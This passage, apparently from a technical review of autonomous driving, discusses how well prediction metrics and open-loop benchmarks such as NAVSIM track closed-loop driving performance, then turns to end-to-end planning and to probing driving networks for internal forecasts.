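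When Tran and colleagues counted prediction errors only for road users that might affect the ego vehicle's plan, the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance shrank by only 17% with RVO and 12% with DESPOT.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, also reward a predictor for covering several possible manoeuvres when a scene looks dangerous. Their score is

$$S = P_c\,D - (1 - P_c)\,\text{ADE},$$

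where P_c is a network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and D measures how widely the candidate paths spread.

A test of the new score on 9,059 nuScenes scenes used one planner and three predictors. For each predictor, the correlation between accuracy (negative ADE) and driving performance was between −0.34 and −0.40, so the car tended to drive worse in scenes with more accurate forecasts, possibly because fast, open roads produce larger position errors but also quicker journeys. The new score correlated with driving performance in the right direction, but only at 0.18 to 0.27, accounting for about 3% to 7% of the variation.

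These correlations compare scenes for one predictor at a time, so they are weak evidence about which predictor to choose. The spread D does not depend on whether the paths are plausible, so a predictor that scattered its paths at random could score well in dangerous scenes. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to positions a vehicle could physically reach.

For complete driving systems, a more successful approach is to check the planned path for its consequences. The NAVSIM benchmark follows the path for 4 s through recorded traffic and calculates

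$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the ego vehicle avoids causing collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC time to collision, C comfort and EP progress. A safe, comfortable plan with a progress value of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92. A plan that would make the ego vehicle hit another car can score zero even if it stays close to the human driver's path.

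Wang and colleagues compared this score, here out of 100, with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. The rank correlation across eight systems was 0.90. The table shows five of the eight. UniAD and Hydra-NeXt have higher driving scores here than in the earlier comparison because slow driving is counted separately in these results.

| System | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes without an infraction |
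|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2023) | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| Hydra-NeXt (2025) | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| SafeDrive (2026) | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 (2026) | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DriveSuprim (2025) | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

A correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from only eight systems, and newer systems may be better at everything. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight on NAVSIM but ranked fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because they also say these driving scores exclude such penalties. VADv2, another of the eight, made slightly less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM but had a much higher driving score, 76.2.

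NAVSIM's recorded traffic cannot react either. If the ego vehicle cuts in, the recorded car continues on its path even when a real driver would have to brake hard. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through roadworks, gives another reason to test with reactive traffic. Its two planners scored within 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but one made more progress and the other committed fewer infractions. Replaying a recording could not have shown this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

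Ordinary traffic may also be too easy a test. *CriticalScenes* (2026) cites NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that adds dangerous situations to reconstructed nuScenes scenes, as evidence that good open-loop results do not guarantee safe behaviour in emergencies.

### Planning directly from sensor data

Another way to deal with the mismatch is to train prediction and planning together, so that training rewards forecasts that help the car drive. In a system of separate modules, the planner receives only tracks, a few candidate paths and their probabilities. A camera image may show a flashing indicator or turned front wheels, but that information is lost if the tracks don't include it. Training everything together lets the network pass on whatever helps planning.

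Most current end-to-end systems still have internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as end-to-end if training adjusts the whole system towards the final driving task. UniAD, for example, has separate parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. These parts exchange learned vectors instead of finished lists of objects, and errors in the plan help to train the earlier parts.

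A company can also combine only prediction and planning while keeping a separate detector and tracker. Waymo did this in its scaling study by turning its predictors into planners. For the smallest network, the extra training took about a thousandth of the computation already used to train it, and the share was even smaller for the others. A network that learns to predict how people drive seems to learn most of what it needs to drive the ego vehicle in a similar way.

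A system that combines the tasks still has to anticipate other drivers. The ego vehicle must slow down before a car cuts in, whether the system represents the cut-in as a path on a map or as a pattern inside a neural network.

The best evidence for end-to-end driving is its rapid improvement. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes completed without an infraction rose from 16.4% with UniAD to 70.0% with SparseDriveV2. The comparison includes only end-to-end systems, so it does not show whether they drive better than systems with separate modules. Joint training does not guarantee better forecasts. In the nuScenes test described earlier, UniAD predicted other vehicles slightly less well than a separate predictor that used the same detections.

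Systems that learn by copying human driving are also limited by their recordings, which contain few examples of a car recovering from its own mistakes. A small deviation can therefore take the car into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tracks this drift by reporting position error and collisions every half second for six seconds.

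Simulated teachers can provide examples of recovery, but a teacher program that is given the position of every hidden car may brake for a car that the cameras can't detect. According to Guan and colleagues, a more cautious teacher with realistic sensing can be easier to learn from.

### Finding out why a combined system failed

Engineers can compare the forecast with what happened if the software has separate modules. After the June 2022 crash, for example, Cruise could establish that its software had predicted a right turn. Guan and colleagues warn that in a single network it can be unclear which part caused a bad plan.

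A network can also score well on open-loop tests without any information about other traffic. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a small network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration. Most of the time a car keeps moving much as it was, so a prediction that continues its present motion matches the recording well.

Displaying a system's internal forecasts helps explain its driving only if its plan depends on them. Some systems predict other vehicles' paths during training to help the network learn, but don't use those predictions on the road. Written reasoning, such as the text Alpamayo generates, has the same limitation because it may not match the car's actions.

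Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for forecasts inside networks that learned to drive by imitation or by trial and error. They divided the area around the ego vehicle into 64 cells and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal values, which cell a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. If a simple classifier predicts the cell better from these values than from the raw input, the network has computed something about where that vehicle is going.

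More training data improved driving in simulation, but the networks often predicted the critical vehicle's path too late in near-collisions. Removing other vehicles at random made the networks drive worse, although an emptier road should be easier. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks partly relied on irrelevant vehicles.

The researchers then changed the networks' internal values to encode the correct forecast. The ego vehicle's plan, as decoded from the networks, often became safer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between error and driving score, because the experiment changed the forecast directly. But it measured only the decoded plans, not crashes avoided on the road. The networks also received the positions of other vehicles as input, so the results may not carry over fully to systems that start from camera images.

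Engineers can still check a combined system's plan, because most current systems output a path instead of steering and pedal commands. Separate software can reject a path that leaves the road or breaks a minimum-distance rule such as RSS. To apply a distance rule, however, that software needs its own reliable track of the car ahead.
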